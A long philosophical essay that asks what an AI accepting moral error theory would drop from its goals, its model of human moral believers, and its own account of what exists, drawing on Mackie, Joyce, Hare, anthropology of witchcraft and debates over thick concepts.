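# Dropping moral concepts from an AI's goals versus from its model of human believers

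## Moral error theory and the goals of an artificial agent

Moral error theory is a position in metaethics, the study of what moral judgements are and what could make them true. Error theorists hold that moral judgements are beliefs that claim moral facts, and that there are no such facts. For example, someone who judges that stealing is wrong believes that stealing has the property of wrongness. Error theorists think nothing has that property, or the property of moral goodness, so this judgement and all others of its kind are untrue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* compares this with an atheist's view of the sentence "God loves you". The believer means it as a statement of fact, but the atheist thinks there is no God to make it true.

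Moral error theory needs both the claim that people who make moral judgments are trying to state truths and the claim that they fail. As Isserow (2017) points out in *What to do when the world doesn't play along*, a football crowd that shouts "boo" states no truth, but nobody is an error theorist about football chants, because the crowd was not trying to state one. A villager who complains that a dragon is wreaking havoc on the village is trying to state a truth, and fails because there are no dragons.

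Moral error theorists reject only sentences that attribute a moral property to something, such as "stealing is wrong". They can accept "Augustine believed that stealing pears was wrong", because asserting it commits the speaker only to a claim about what Augustine believed. They can also accept "stealing is not morally wrong". In ordinary conversation, that sentence implies that stealing is permissible, but error theorists reject moral permissibility too, so an AI that accepted error theory and concluded that everything is now allowed would have misunderstood it.

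### Why some philosophers accept it

The philosopher J. L. Mackie gave the theory its name in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977). His arguments, as Richard Joyce reconstructs them in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mackie's Arguments for the Moral Error Theory*, start from moral disagreement and from how strange moral facts would have to be. Some cultures approve of monogamy and others do not, and Mackie thought it more likely that the moral views followed from the marriage customs than that one culture had better access to the moral facts. Moral facts would be strange because "Don't murder children" applies to a man even if he enjoys murdering children and has no desire that stopping would satisfy. The rules of chess also apply regardless of what players want, but people made chess, and anyone may decline to play. Moral requirements are supposed to bind people with no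 institution behind them, and Mackie could find nothing in the natural world that would make them binding. His readers dispute whether he thought all moral judgements involve this mistaken commitment. Moberger, in *Not Just Errors*, takes him to mean that only some do, and *Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist* denies that he held the theory.

Joyce's own argument, in a 2001 book, is about reasons. Dines (2023), in *Ethics Without Errors*, explains it with Joyce's example of Celadus, who fights as a gladiator against his will. The rules of the arena forbid throwing sand in an opponent's eyes, and Celadus will die if he obeys them. The rules apply to him but give him no reason that ought to move him. But if someone murders rivals to win promotion and explains that he values his career more than morality, nobody thinks this releases him from the obligation not to murder. Joyce concludes that a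 moral obligation requires a reason that holds whatever the agent wants and that no institution supplies. He then argues that there can be no such reason, because what a person has reason to do depends on what would serve that person's desires after careful deliberation.

The argument's weak point, if it has one, is that careful deliberation might lead everyone to the same desires. Michael Smith, whose account of rationality is otherwise close to Joyce's, expects that fully rational people would come to want the same things in the same circumstances. If they all wanted a dropped wallet returned, for instance, everyone would have a reason to return it, whatever desires they began with. Joyce doubts that they would agree. Dines doubts it too, partly because philosophers who have argued about morality full-time for decades have not converged, but he rejects a universal error theory because he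 thinks people cannot do without ethical thought in practice.

Other critics deny that moral talk commits speakers to such peculiar reasons, or accept that it does but find nothing peculiar about them. It may be impossible to settle whether moral talk carries this commitment. David Lewis thought that, strictly speaking, Mackie was right and there are no values, but that, loosely speaking, something humbler could deserve the name well enough. Lewis considered the choice between these ways of speaking "mainly a matter of temperament".

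### The realist and the expressivist

Moral realists and error theorists agree that moral judgements purport to report facts, but realists think some of these judgements are true and error theorists think none are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) opens by comparing the claim that Nigel has an obligation to keep his promise with the claim that Nyx is a black cat. Each purports to report a fact and is true if things are that way. Many realists think that moral facts are natural facts under another description, much as water turned out to be H2O although nobody could have learned that from the meaning of the word "water". Some philosophers accept moral facts but think they depend on minds, as the price of a diamond does. Whether or not these philosophers count as realists, they also think that some moral judgements are true.

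Moral realists and their critics disagree about whether moral facts explain anything that happens, which matters for any system built to predict things. Mackie and Gilbert Harman argued that they explain nothing, not even people's moral beliefs. Given their upbringing and culture, people would hold the same moral beliefs even if there were no moral facts. Nicholas Sturgeon replied that moral facts explain a good deal. In his example, Hitler's depravity explains what he did, and he would not have done it had he not been depraved. A forecaster that ignores depravity is therefore missing a cause if Sturgeon is right, but loses nothing if Harman is right, as long as it still accounts for the psychology and the history.

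Expressivists, whom older books call non-cognitivists, reject the first half of error theory, that moral judgements are claims of fact. A. J. Ayer said that "stealing money is wrong" amounts to "Stealing money!!" in a tone of disapproval. Expressivists therefore don't have to explain what wrongness is, since on their account nobody has attributed it to anything. But they have a well-known difficulty with logic. Someone who says "if stealing is wrong, then encouraging your brother to steal is wrong" does not express disapproval of stealing in the first clause, yet the sentence makes sense and people can draw valid conclusions from it. Simon Blackburn and others have tried at length to explain how expressivists can account for such sentences, but whether they have succeeded is disputed. An AI persuaded by Ayer would have no false moral beliefs to give up, because it would not count moral judgements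 as beliefs.

### What it is to drop a term

Before Lavoisier, chemists explained burning by phlogiston, a substance they believed combustible materials contain and release when they burn. After adopting the oxygen theory, chemists stopped asserting that anything is phlogiston and stopped using phlogiston to explain or predict anything. Dropping a term from a theory means giving up both of these uses. Historians still use the word, and can truthfully write that Georg Stahl believed in phlogiston.

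Richard Joyce, in *The Myth of Morality* (2001), uses phlogiston as his model for an error theory. The example is useful partly because it shows how a whole community can use a word without trouble and still be wrong about it. Chemists agreed on where to apply "phlogiston", and could point at a flame and say it was escaping. The term failed because other things they believed about phlogiston were false, above all that bodies store it and release it when they burn. Stahl could not have saved his theory by saying he had meant oxygen all along.

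Some words stay in use even after people give up a false belief tied to them. People once thought of motion as change of position in absolute space, and of water as an element. Both beliefs were false, but we still use "motion" and "water". To tell which words can survive such a mistake, Joyce imagines a foreign people who have a similar word but lack the belief in question, and asks whether we would still translate their word by ours. Dines reports a second test from the same book, which asks what the word was for. People called women witches in order to refer to women with supernatural powers, so the word lost its purpose once people stopped believing in those powers, whereas nobody had ever needed motion to be absolute. Much of the argument over moral error theory is about whether "good" resembles "witch" or "water". Joyce admits that his translation test gives no general procedure for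 deciding.

He has another example, closer to the case of an AI among human beings. European explorers in the Pacific encountered the concept *tapu*, a kind of forbiddenness involving pollution that can pass from objects to people and that washing rituals can remove. An explorer who thinks that nothing is tapu can still say "that is tapu" as shorthand for "the islanders consider that tapu". He needs the concept to describe the islanders, but not to decide what he himself may touch.

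### World model, goal and latent variable

None of these philosophers was writing about machines, so applying their theory to an AI is an extrapolation. It also assumes, for the sake of argument, that error theory is true, which most of the people named above would dispute.

A standard description of an agent has two parts, a world model and a goal. The world model represents what exists and how it behaves, and the agent uses it to predict what would follow from each action it could take. The goal ranks those predicted outcomes. In the usual notation, the world model assigns a probability P(o | a) to each outcome o if the agent takes action a, the goal assigns each outcome a number U(o), and the agent takes the action with the highest sum of P(o | a) × U(o) over all outcomes.

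Suppose that a cleaning robot finds a wallet on the floor of a railway station. According to its world model, the owner will get the wallet back with probability 0.8 if the robot carries it to the lost-property office, which costs ten minutes of cleaning, and with probability 0.3 if the robot leaves it where it is. If the goal assigns 1 to outcomes in which the owner has the wallet and 0 to the rest, carrying it scores 0.8 against 0.3, and off the robot goes to the office. If the goal counts minutes of cleaning, the robot leaves the wallet on the floor. The predictions are the same in both cases and neither robot has made a mistake about the station. (Smith's hope that rational agents will converge would have to extend to the second robot too, which is asking rather a lot of deliberation.)

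Error theory, even in its widest form, affects neither goal, since neither mentions anything moral. Some error theorists, including Bart Streumer, now extend the theory from morality to every claim about what anyone ought to do or believe, including claims about prudence and about taking the means to one's ends. Williams observes in *Revolutionary Normative Subjectivism* that this still leaves empirical statements about what an agent desires and what would bring it about. "Carrying the wallet makes its return more likely" can be true, though Streumer would reject the further claim that the robot therefore ought to carry it.

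A third robot has the goal "bring about whatever is good". It can rank things only if "good" picks out something in its world model, and if error theory is correct, "good" picks out nothing there. AI researchers call it an ontological crisis when an agent's goal is stated in terms that its new world model no longer contains.

World models also contain things that no sensor registers. The robot cannot observe how much charge is left in its battery, so it infers the charge from the voltage. A quantity that a model infers but never observes directly is a latent variable, and other people's beliefs are latent variables too. If Ana manages the station and believes that returning the wallet is good, the robot can infer her belief only from her words and conduct, but it can then predict that she will complain about a wallet left on the floor. A designer could add a second latent variable for the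 goodness of returning wallets, which would belong to the act itself and be meant to explain why Ana and most other people approve of it. Harman and Sturgeon were in effect arguing over whether this second variable explains anything. An error theorist would say that it corresponds to nothing real, but would keep the variable for Ana's belief.

The division into world model and goal suits a traditional chess program, whose programmers write the rules of the game and the formula for scoring positions as separate pieces of code. It suits a trained language model much less well. Training gradually adjusts billions of numbers in a network so that it gets better at predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. Further training then favours answers that human raters, other models or automatic checks score highly. The measure of success is part of the training program, not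 the model. In the trained model, what it has learned about the world and what steers its answers are mixed together in one large set of numbers, with no separate part that specifies a goal.

Developers write instructions and training documents that describe how they want a model to behave. The model processes or learns from these texts, but people have to test it to find out how far they govern its behaviour. Nobody can determine the goal from training scores either, because two models that did equally well in training may act differently in a situation that training never covered. Researchers who attribute a goal to a language model treat the goal itself as a latent variable, which they infer from the model's behaviour and the activity inside the network.

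An engineer could delete "good" from the third robot's goal without changing anything the robot represents about Ana. A language model has no separate goal that could be edited this way, and it learned the word "good" from text in which people praise, advise, quote and report one another's opinions, often within one paragraph. If either kind of AI came to accept moral error theory, what would it drop, and would it drop it from its goals, its model of what people believe, or both?

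## Three places where an AI can hold the concept "good"

An AI could hold the concept "good" in its goals, in its model of what people believe, and in its own account of what exists. In the third case, the AI itself would believe that some things are good, much as it might believe that a station is open. Error theorists, who say that nothing is good, dispute only this belief. Whether an AI that agreed with them should also change its goals or its model of what people believe is a separate question.

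### Ana finds a wallet

Suppose Ana finds a wallet with money and the owner's address in it. An AI has to predict whether she will return it, decide what to do with a wallet it finds itself, and answer a bystander who asks whether keeping a wallet is in fact wrong. The prediction depends on what the AI thinks Ana believes, the decision on the AI's goal, and the answer on the AI's own view of the facts.

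Some notation helps to keep these apart. Let r be the outcome in which the owner gets the wallet back.

- G(r) means that r is good. It attributes a property to an outcome, and an AI that has it in its account of what exists is claiming that the outcome really has the property.
- U(r) = w × G(r) − c(r) is a goal with "good" as one of its terms. Here c(r) is the number of minutes that r costs the AI, and w is the number of minutes the AI will give up for a good outcome. Using "good" like this, to rank one's own options, is its evaluative use.
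- B(Ana, G(r)) means that Ana believes r is good. It is a latent variable attached to Ana. Using "good" only to say what someone else believes is its ascriptive use.

"Wrong" works in the same way, as a property of acts.

Suppose an AI thinks returning wallets is good, so G(r) = 1, and w is 30. If a ten-minute trip to the lost-property office is certain to return the wallet, the trip scores 30 − 10 = 20. Leaving the wallet on the floor scores 0, so the AI makes the trip.

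Suppose the AI is predicting whether Ana will return the wallet. It is 90% confident that she believes keeping it is wrong, and it estimates that people who believe this return wallets 80% of the time and other people 30% of the time. The probability that she returns it is then 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75. This calculation doesn't use the AI's own opinion about keeping wallets.

Suppose the AI accepts error theory and removes G(r) from its account of what exists. The prediction stays at 0.75, because Ana talks and behaves as she did before. But the goal still contains the term w × G(r), which no longer refers to anything, so the AI faces an ontological crisis. If the AI had instead kept G(r) and set w to zero, it would have stopped going to the office, but could still have held that returning wallets is good and that Ana thinks so too. If it had lost only the variable for Ana's belief, it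 could still have called the return good and gone to the office, but would have needed another way to predict her.

The three are logically independent, so a programmer could build an AI with any combination of them. In a trained network, an engineer who interfered with one might still damage the others.

Philosophers have their own reason for separating an agent's account of what exists from its goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* explains that beliefs and desires have opposite "directions of fit". If a wallet is not in the drawer, that is a reason to stop believing it is there, but not a reason to stop wanting it there. Similarly, an argument for error theory is an argument against believing that returning wallets is good, not against wanting people to get their wallets back. Margaret Little suggests, however, that a single state of mind in a virtuous person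 could be both a belief that something ought to be promoted and a desire that it come about. If such a person lost the belief, they might well lose the desire too.

### What a belief report commits the speaker to

"Ana believes that keeping the wallet is wrong" can be true even if nothing is morally wrong, just as the sentence about Augustine and the pears can. The words after "believes that" identify Ana's belief, and the speaker does not assert them. "Ana believes that p" therefore implies neither p nor not-p.

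If you say that Ana knows, realises or has discovered that keeping the wallet is wrong, you are agreeing with her that it is wrong. So an AI that accepted error theory could say that Ana believes this, but not that she knows it. It could also say that she returned the wallet because she believed keeping it was wrong, but not that she returned it because keeping it was wrong.

A designer has to choose how a machine will store such beliefs. A common approach in logic represents Ana's beliefs as the set of possible situations that fit everything she believes, and counts her as believing p if p holds in all of them. She can be mistaken because the set may not include the actual situation. But on some versions of error theory, moral facts are impossible, not just absent. No possible situation would then contain a wrong act, so none would fit Ana's beliefs and the set would be empty. Every sentence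 holds in all members of an empty set, so Ana would count as believing everything. The designer can avoid this by storing the belief as something like a sentence that Ana accepts.

### Inverted commas and the amoralist

R. M. Hare, a British philosopher who was not an error theorist, thought that "good" and "ought" get their meaning mainly from being used to commend things and to tell people how to act. But he noticed that people also use these words without doing either. *Logic Fact and representation* (Rønnow-Rasmussen 1993) quotes his example of someone who says "You ought to go and call on the So-and-sos" and means only that a certain set of people would expect the visit. Hare called this the "inverted-commas" use, and thought people slide into it as their standards settle and become "ossified". Rønnow-Rasmussen finds this puzzling, because having settled standards does not seem enough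 to make someone stop wanting people to keep to them. An AI could instead arrive at this use by deciding that nothing is good and continuing to talk to people who disagree.

Hare also had to explain sentences such as "Is that a good movie?", which commends nothing. He said we understand the question because we understand "That is a good movie", know how questions work, and can "put the two together". As Rønnow-Rasmussen complains, Hare never explained how we do this. But if he was roughly right, his account also applies to "Ana believes that returning it is good", and to understand that report, an AI has to know what Ana would be doing if she said "Returning it is good" herself.

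A belief report makes clear whose opinion it gives, but a sentence that uses "wrong" in Hare's inverted-commas sense looks like the speaker's own moral judgement, and the inverted commas can't be heard in speech. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a criminal who regrets nothing but wants the court to go easy on him, so he pretends to be sorry and calls his own crime "wrong". If an AI that accepted error theory told the bystander "Yes, keeping it would be wrong", and meant only that people around here think so, the bystander would take this as the AI's own judgement. "Most people here would think so" gives the same information without misleading the bystander.

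The criminal is a version of what philosophers call the amoralist, someone who seems to make moral judgements but has no motive to act on them. Bromwich (2013) describes a milder case in *Motivational Internalism and the Challenge of Amoralism*. Just before the polls close, you convince a friend that he morally ought to vote. He agrees, but says he is going to bed and doesn't see why the fact that he ought to vote gives him any motive to do it. Motivational internalists think nobody can sincerely make a moral judgement about what to do without having some motive to act on it, so either the friend has a motive after all or he has not really made the judgement. Motivational externalists think he may have made the judgement and not care.

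Lenman (1999), in *The Externalist and the Amoralist*, defends internalism by using Hare's inverted commas to account for apparent amoralists. On this account, when they call something good, they are making "an effectively sociological claim" about what people conventionally regard as good. David Brink, an externalist, objects that this does not take the amoralist seriously enough. Lenman replies that once we can explain apparently amoral people this way, we need not suppose that the kind of amoralist Brink describes exists.

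In the notation above, Brink's amoralist has G(r) in his own account of what exists but sets w to zero. Lenman's amoralist has no G(r) of his own and represents only other people's beliefs about it. Internalists would therefore object to the earlier step where the AI set w to zero but still held that returning wallets is good, because they would say that whatever it still stored under G was no longer a moral judgement. The objection would not apply to an AI that accepted error theory, since it would have given up G(r), and internalists and their opponents agree that someone can know what other people call wrong without caring about it.

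Lenman adds that not everyone could use "good" in inverted commas. If everybody meant by "good" what their fellows consider good, they would mean what their fellows consider to be what their fellows consider good, and so on without end. The inverted-commas use depends on other people who use the word in earnest. An AI that lives among people like Ana can describe their earnest use, but a society of such AIs with only one another to describe would have no earnest use to report.

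### Four agents and a wallet

Of the eight possible combinations, four are especially useful for seeing what each place does.

| Agent | "Good" in its own account of what exists | "Good" in its goal | "Good" in its model of believers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary moral agent | yes | yes | yes |
| Agent that only ascribes | no | no | yes |
| Moraliser that cannot model moralisers | yes | yes | no |
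| Agent with no moral concept | no | no | no |

The ordinary moral agent predicts that Ana will probably return the wallet, takes the wallet it found to the office, and tells the bystander that keeping a found wallet is wrong. If error theory is true, the agent is mistaken in what it tells the bystander and in believing that it went to the office for the sake of something good, but its prediction about Ana is no less accurate.

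An agent that only ascribes makes the same prediction. It tells the bystander that nothing is morally wrong, and it should add that this doesn't give permission to keep the wallet and that most people would think badly of anyone who did. What it does with a wallet it finds itself depends on the rest of its goal. If the only other term is the minutes spent, it leaves the wallet on the floor. But if its designers gave it the goal U(r) = 30 × H(r) − c(r), where H(r) is 1 when the owner has the wallet and c(r) is the minutes spent, the trip still scores 20 and the agent goes to the office as before. So an AI that doesn't use "good" to evaluate anything need not behave like an amoralist.

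The AI might also understand Ana's principles better than she does. Lenman points out that an amoralist may think he is better at applying a society's moral code than those who accept it, and may be right, just as an atheist may be better than believers at interpreting Scripture. But he can't make the code up. Someone can invent a religion with whatever gods he likes, but if he offers it as an interpretation of St Paul's theology, nobody will understand what he means. Although error theorists think there are no moral facts, there are facts about what Ana believes, and the AI can get those wrong.

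The moraliser that cannot model moralisers returns a wallet it finds and gives the bystander a firm answer. To predict what Ana will do, it can use only its own view that returning wallets is good. If it assumes that people do what is good, it will predict Ana correctly as long as she agrees with it. But if Ana thinks finders may keep small sums, the agent will still expect her to hand in five-euro notes. When she pockets one, it can conclude that she acted badly, but not that she disagrees with it about what is good.

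An agent with no moral concept anywhere can still represent what Ana would gain by keeping the wallet, how much trouble it would be to return it, and how likely she is to get caught. A large field experiment suggests how such an agent could go wrong. In *Civic honesty around the globe*, Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues (2019) had research assistants hand 17,303 "lost" wallets to employees at places such as banks, museums, post offices, hotels and police stations in 355 cities in 40 countries. Each assistant said he had found the wallet in the street, then left. The researchers waited up to 100 days to see whether the employee emailed the owner. Employees reported 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those containing the local equivalent of $13.45. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Poland, the researchers also tried $94.15. Across those three countries, employees reported 46%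 of the wallets with no money, 61% of those with the smaller sum and 72% of those with the larger.

An agent that considered only gains and penalties would be expected to report fewer wallets as the money increased, unless it thought the risk of punishment rose too. But security cameras, onlookers and differences in lost-property laws between American states did not explain the pattern, and survey respondents did not report expecting a larger reward for returning more money. Cohn and colleagues think people had two other motives. Employees were 9.2 percentage points more likely to report a wallet that also contained a key, which is valuable to the owner and useless to anyone else, so some of them evidently cared about the owner. Survey respondents also said that failing to return a wallet would feel more like stealing if it held more money, which suggests that people did not want to see themselves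 as thieves.

People predict these results badly. Offered a cash bonus for accuracy, 299 members of the public predicted average American rates of 73% with no money, 65% with the smaller sum and 55% with the larger. The average forecasts of 279 academic economists were 69%, 69% and 66%. Members of the public expected self-interest to grow with the sum and gave little weight to people's reluctance to feel like thieves.

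These forecasters all had moral concepts, so the experiment did not test an agent without any. They gave too little weight to a motive, not wanting to see yourself as a thief, that such an agent might be unable to represent at all. This motive is not quite the same as believing that keeping the wallet is wrong, but it would be odd to find it in someone with no such belief. The agent could still learn the return rates for wallets by counting, without any idea why people return them, but it would have to count again for lost phones and for customers who get too much change.

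### Having a concept and thinking that it applies

An AI that gives up the concept "wrong" may seem unable to say that Ana believes keeping the wallet is wrong. Sawyer (2014) remarks in *Minds and Morals* that without the concept of a penguin, she could not think about penguins as penguins. Similarly, an AI that had entirely lost the concept "wrong" could record that Ana says "wrong" and hands in wallets, but could not represent her as believing that keeping them is wrong.

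That is a good reason not to remove the concept from every place at once, but it doesn't show that anything is wrong, because someone can grasp a concept without believing that it applies to anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* gives "blasphemous" and "sinful" as terms that atheists are likely to object to because they reject the associated values. An atheist may think that nothing is blasphemous, but he needs to know what blasphemy is supposed to be to understand why a joke has upset his neighbours. Similarly, an AI that accepted error theory would no longer believe that anything is wrong, but it would still need to grasp the concept to model Ana.

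A person can also stop being guided by a concept and still use it well. In an example Sawyer borrows from Mark Greenberg, a political philosopher named Alice comes to believe that equality has no value and that fairness is only equality in disguise. She can still tell which procedures are fair, but their fairness no longer motivates her. Sawyer finds it implausible that Alice has lost the concept, or that she now reports only what other people call fair. Alice gives up less than an error theorist would, since she still thinks that some procedures are fair. Sawyer thinks Alice's grasp of fairness must be incomplete, because a full grasp would motivate her. If so, an AI that is unmoved by wrongness has an incomplete grasp of it too. But Sawyer also holds that people can grasp a concept to different degrees and can think with concepts they only partly grasp.

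To predict Ana, the AI would need to do more than sort acts into right and wrong as she does. Bromwich illustrates this with a character she takes from the philosopher Tyler Burge and calls Albert. Albert can pick out sofas as reliably as anyone, but he has come to believe that they are works of art or religious objects and that most of them would collapse if anyone sat down. He doesn't understand what a sofa is, so he would be little use in predicting where tired guests will go. Similarly, an AI that labelled acts "wrong" exactly as Ana does, but didn't know that she tries to avoid such acts and resents them in others, would be little use in predicting her.

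The AI therefore has to know how moral beliefs affect people's lives. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* reports that Bernard Williams thought an anthropologist had to go further and "grasp imaginatively" the evaluative point of a concept such as "chaste" to follow how people apply it to new cases.

Internalists might say that even this is too little, because nobody really understands a moral judgement without being moved by it. But that condition applies to people who make moral judgements, and the AI only attributes one to Ana. If internalists are right, the AI can infer from her belief that she has at least some motive to return the wallet. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a woman who protests outside an abortion clinic comes to believe that abortion is permissible. Internalists and externalists both expect her to stop protesting, though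 externalists explain this by her wish to do what is right.

Sawyer's theory of concepts raises a more serious problem for error theorists. She thinks that people can acquire a basic concept, one not built from other concepts, only through contact with things it applies to. If "wrong" is a basic concept and nothing is wrong, then nobody has the concept, so Ana has no belief about wrongness for the AI to report. An error theorist can reply that "wrong" is a compound concept. On Joyce's account, for example, calling an act wrong implies that everyone has a reason not to do it, whatever they want and whether or not any institution forbids it. Sawyer allows that people can have compound concepts that apply to nothing, such as H2O in a world that contains hydrogen and oxygen but no water. People have encountered reasons, wants and institutions, so on Joyce's account Ana could have built the concept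 without encountering a wrong act.

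## Understanding a moral belief without sharing it

Anthropologists often have to describe beliefs that they think are false. E. E. Evans-Pritchard, a British anthropologist, spent twenty months among the Azande of central Africa. He opens *The Notion of Witchcraft explains Unfortunate Events*, a chapter of his 1937 book about them, by remarking that witches, as the Azande conceive them, "clearly cannot exist". He then works out when Azande blame witchcraft and when they don't. An AI that thought nothing was good, but still had to predict what Ana would do with a wallet, would be in much the same position.

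### Termites and the second spear

A Zande granary is a heavy structure of beams and clay, and people sit under it in the heat of the day. Termites eat the supports, so now and then a granary collapses on somebody. Azande know about the termites, and they know that people sit there for the shade. But they also ask why the granary fell just when those particular people were underneath, and they attribute that to witchcraft, while Evans-Pritchard would have called it a coincidence.

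They use a comparison from hunting to explain how the two causes fit together. The man who spears an animal first shares the meat with the man who spears it second, and both count as having killed it. If an elephant kills a man, the elephant is the first spear and witchcraft is the second.

Azande don't blame witchcraft for everything. A man who lies, steals or commits adultery cannot escape punishment by saying that a witch made him do it. Evans-Pritchard heard this excuse only once, from a man who had lied to him, and everybody present laughed. If a potter leaves a pebble in the clay and the pot cracks, other people blame bad workmanship, though the potter will probably blame witchcraft. If the king has had a man executed, it is treason to say that witchcraft killed him.

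An accusation also requires an enemy, as Evans-Pritchard explained in *Witchcraft* (1935). A man who falls ill asks an oracle which witch is responsible, but he gives it only the names of people he is on bad terms with. Someone who knew about the illness and the quarrels could often guess the name in advance without believing in witches. Knowing that Azande do not accuse nobles would also help.

Evans-Pritchard pieced these rules together from dozens of particular cases, because he thought it useless to ask people what they believed about witchcraft in general. He also argued with people. When a boy cut his toe on a tree stump and the cut festered, Evans-Pritchard told him that he had been careless and that the stump had grown there naturally. The boy agreed about the stump, but said he had been watching out for stumps, as every Zande does, and asked why this cut had festered when most heal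 quickly. When Evans-Pritchard assured a woodcarver named Kisanga that his neighbours wished him well, Kisanga held up a split bowl as evidence that they did not.

Evans-Pritchard concluded that reasoning against the belief was useless, because the belief was coherent and people expressed it in their actions every day. He expected it to weaken only when the institutions around it did. An AI that accepted error theory could make the same kind of mistake as a visitor who expected the boy to give in. Ana may hear all of Mackie's arguments, find no answer to them, and still return the wallet.

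### Living by the oracle

Evans-Pritchard writes that after a while he applied the idea of witchcraft as spontaneously as the Azande did. He also kept a supply of the poison for their most trusted oracle. Azande give the poison to a chicken, ask the oracle a question, and take the answer from whether the chicken dies. He and his household ran their affairs by the answers, and he found this as satisfactory a way of running a home as any other he knew.

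He may have had ordinary reasons. His neighbours would accept a decision that came from the oracle, and many household questions matter so little that the oracle could settle them as well as a person could. But he had set out to describe how Azande made decisions and ended up making some of his own the same way, without changing his mind about witches. Similarly, an AI that no longer used "good" to choose its actions could end up using it again for some decisions, if the people it worked with would cooperate only with decisions that it could defend in moral terms.

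Other anthropologists have found it harder to stay outside the beliefs they study. Jeanne Favret-Saada studied witchcraft among farmers in western France around 1970. The farmers would not discuss spells with someone who merely wanted to know about them, because anyone who talked about spells was taking a side in a fight. They began to talk to her when they thought she was under a spell or could lift one. Her experience mainly shows how hard it can be for an outsider to get evidence. An AI can read what many moral believers have written to one another, so it may not have to join in to learn what they think, except where people tell their opinions only to those who share them.

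Tanya Luhrmann's experience is more relevant to the AI. In the 1980s she joined groups in and around London that practised magic. Many of the members were educated people with ordinary jobs. Newcomers usually began doing the rituals before they accepted any theory of magic. They then began to notice events that seemed to fit, learned to talk about them as the others did, and gradually came to find magic plausible. Luhrmann called this "interpretive drift". She did the same exercises and noticed changes in her own experience, but says she never came to believe in magic.

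So practice can change what people notice and feel, and sometimes what they believe. But the newcomers were performing rituals among friends, and many had presumably hoped that magic would work, so their drift does not show that modelling a belief accurately is enough to make anyone adopt it. The comparison with an AI is also loose. If it holds at all, it applies more to an AI that developers train to give moral advice, and reward when people like the advice, than to one that only reads what moral believers write.

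### McDowell's outsider

Evans-Pritchard could state roughly, without mentioning witches, when Azande blame witchcraft. They do so when someone who has an enemy comes to harm despite taking the usual care. A visitor could use that rule to tell which new misfortunes Azande would blame on witchcraft. The philosopher John McDowell argued in 1981 that there may be no such rule for moral concepts.

McDowell was arguing against Mackie, among others. According to Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, McDowell took Mackie to think that people who see value in something are detecting an ordinary feature of it and adding their own attitude. If that were right, every moral concept would correspond to an ordinary feature, which someone without the attitude could learn to detect. McDowell doubted that every moral concept has such a feature. His doubt leads to an argument about outsiders. In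 that argument, "evaluative" terms are those that people use to judge things, such as "good" and "cruel".

1. The things to which a moral concept applies have nothing in common that anyone could describe in non-evaluative terms.
2. To apply a concept to new cases as its users do, a person has to grasp what the things it applies to have in common.
3. An outsider, who does not take part in the users' evaluations, can work only from non-evaluative descriptions.
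4. So an outsider cannot apply a moral concept to new cases as its users do.

Philosophers call the opening claim shapelessness. It is compatible with the common view that two acts cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. On that view, if keeping one wallet is wrong and keeping another is not, there must be another difference between the cases. Perhaps the second wallet's owner had thrown it away. But the view does not imply that all wrong acts share a non-evaluative feature.

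Shapelessness is fairly plausible for "cruel", a thick concept, meaning one that both describes and evaluates. Margaret Little, whom Väyrynen quotes in *Shapelessness in Context*, counts kicking a dog, teasing a sensitive person and forgetting to invite someone to a party as possible ways of being cruel, but not causing pain while performing a spinal tap. Defining cruelty as "causing suffering" would include the spinal tap. "Causing suffering that does the sufferer no good" excludes it but includes beating a proud man at chess. "Causing suffering without a good enough reason" is a better definition, but only because "good enough" is itself evaluative.

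The outsider at least knows what kind of thing can be cruel, since "cruel" can apply only to things that have to do with causing suffering, as Väyrynen remarks in *Thick Concepts and Underdetermination*. "Good" is a thin concept, used mostly to evaluate, and has no such limit, so Ana may call a knife, a friend, or the return of a wallet good. Yet moral goodness might not be shapeless, even if cruelty is. If a simple version of utilitarianism is correct, the good outcomes are the ones that contain more happiness, and an outsider could measure happiness without approving of it.

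Perhaps there is a pattern behind "cruel" too, but it is too complicated for anyone to state. Roberts discusses a similar view from Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka, using the word "tactful". On this view, tactful acts are good because of certain properties related to concern for other people's feelings, but the meaning of the word doesn't specify which ones. An outsider could in principle identify these properties, but would be very unlikely to.

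Those who think "tactful" is shapeless say there is no such set of properties. Roberts points out that it can be tactful to slip out of a conversation unnoticed, and also to stay and draw attention to yourself. It can even be tactful to interrupt someone rudely if he is about to make an embarrassing mistake.

The difference between a pattern that is absent and one that is very hard to find hardly matters for a human outsider, but it matters a great deal for a machine that can compare millions of examples. More examples and more computing power might reveal a pattern that exists, but they won't help if there is none and the examples contain only non-evaluative descriptions of the acts themselves.

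Roberts says that nothing in this discussion establishes shapelessness, and McDowell claimed only to be removing a prejudice against it. Philosophers usually accept it because it would explain why outsiders misjudge new cases, so it can't also prove that outsiders must misjudge them. We would have to test an AI to find out whether it does.

McDowell and his critics are mainly interested in the things that really are cruel or good, and Väyrynen assumes for the sake of argument that the insiders have identified them correctly. If error theory is right and nothing is good, there is no correct list for the AI to reproduce. It needs to know instead which things Ana would call good, and that depends on what goes on in her. Even if those things have nothing else in common, they all get the same reaction from her, and the AI can study that reaction.

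### "Painful", "old" and "selfish"

The premise that an outsider must grasp what the instances of a concept have in common seems too strong for familiar cases. Someone who knows that Ana thinks it cruel to kick a dog can guess what she thinks about kicking a cat. But looking for acts that resemble kicking will not lead him to her view of the party invitation. Resemblance also works well for "good" if he already knows that Ana is talking about lost property, but it helps little in getting from good knives to good friends.

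Väyrynen accepts that people often cannot apply a concept to new cases without understanding it, but he denies that this is specific to evaluative concepts. A burn, a headache and a stubbed toe are all painful, and it is hard to say what they have in common without using "painful" or a similar word. The difficulty also arises for concepts that don't depend on human interests. Terms for bodily structures, such as the names of bones, are not evaluative, but biologists may be unable to say in terms of genes and molecules what all instances of a structure have in common. An animal may develop the same structure even after biologists have disabled one of the genes involved, because other genes can have the same effect.

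If Väyrynen is right, the difficulty with "cruel" shows at most that nobody can say what cruel acts have in common without using the concept of cruelty. That gives an AI another reason to keep the concept in its model of Ana, but no reason to let the concept guide its own choices. Similarly, a doctor can recognise which injuries are painful without being in pain.

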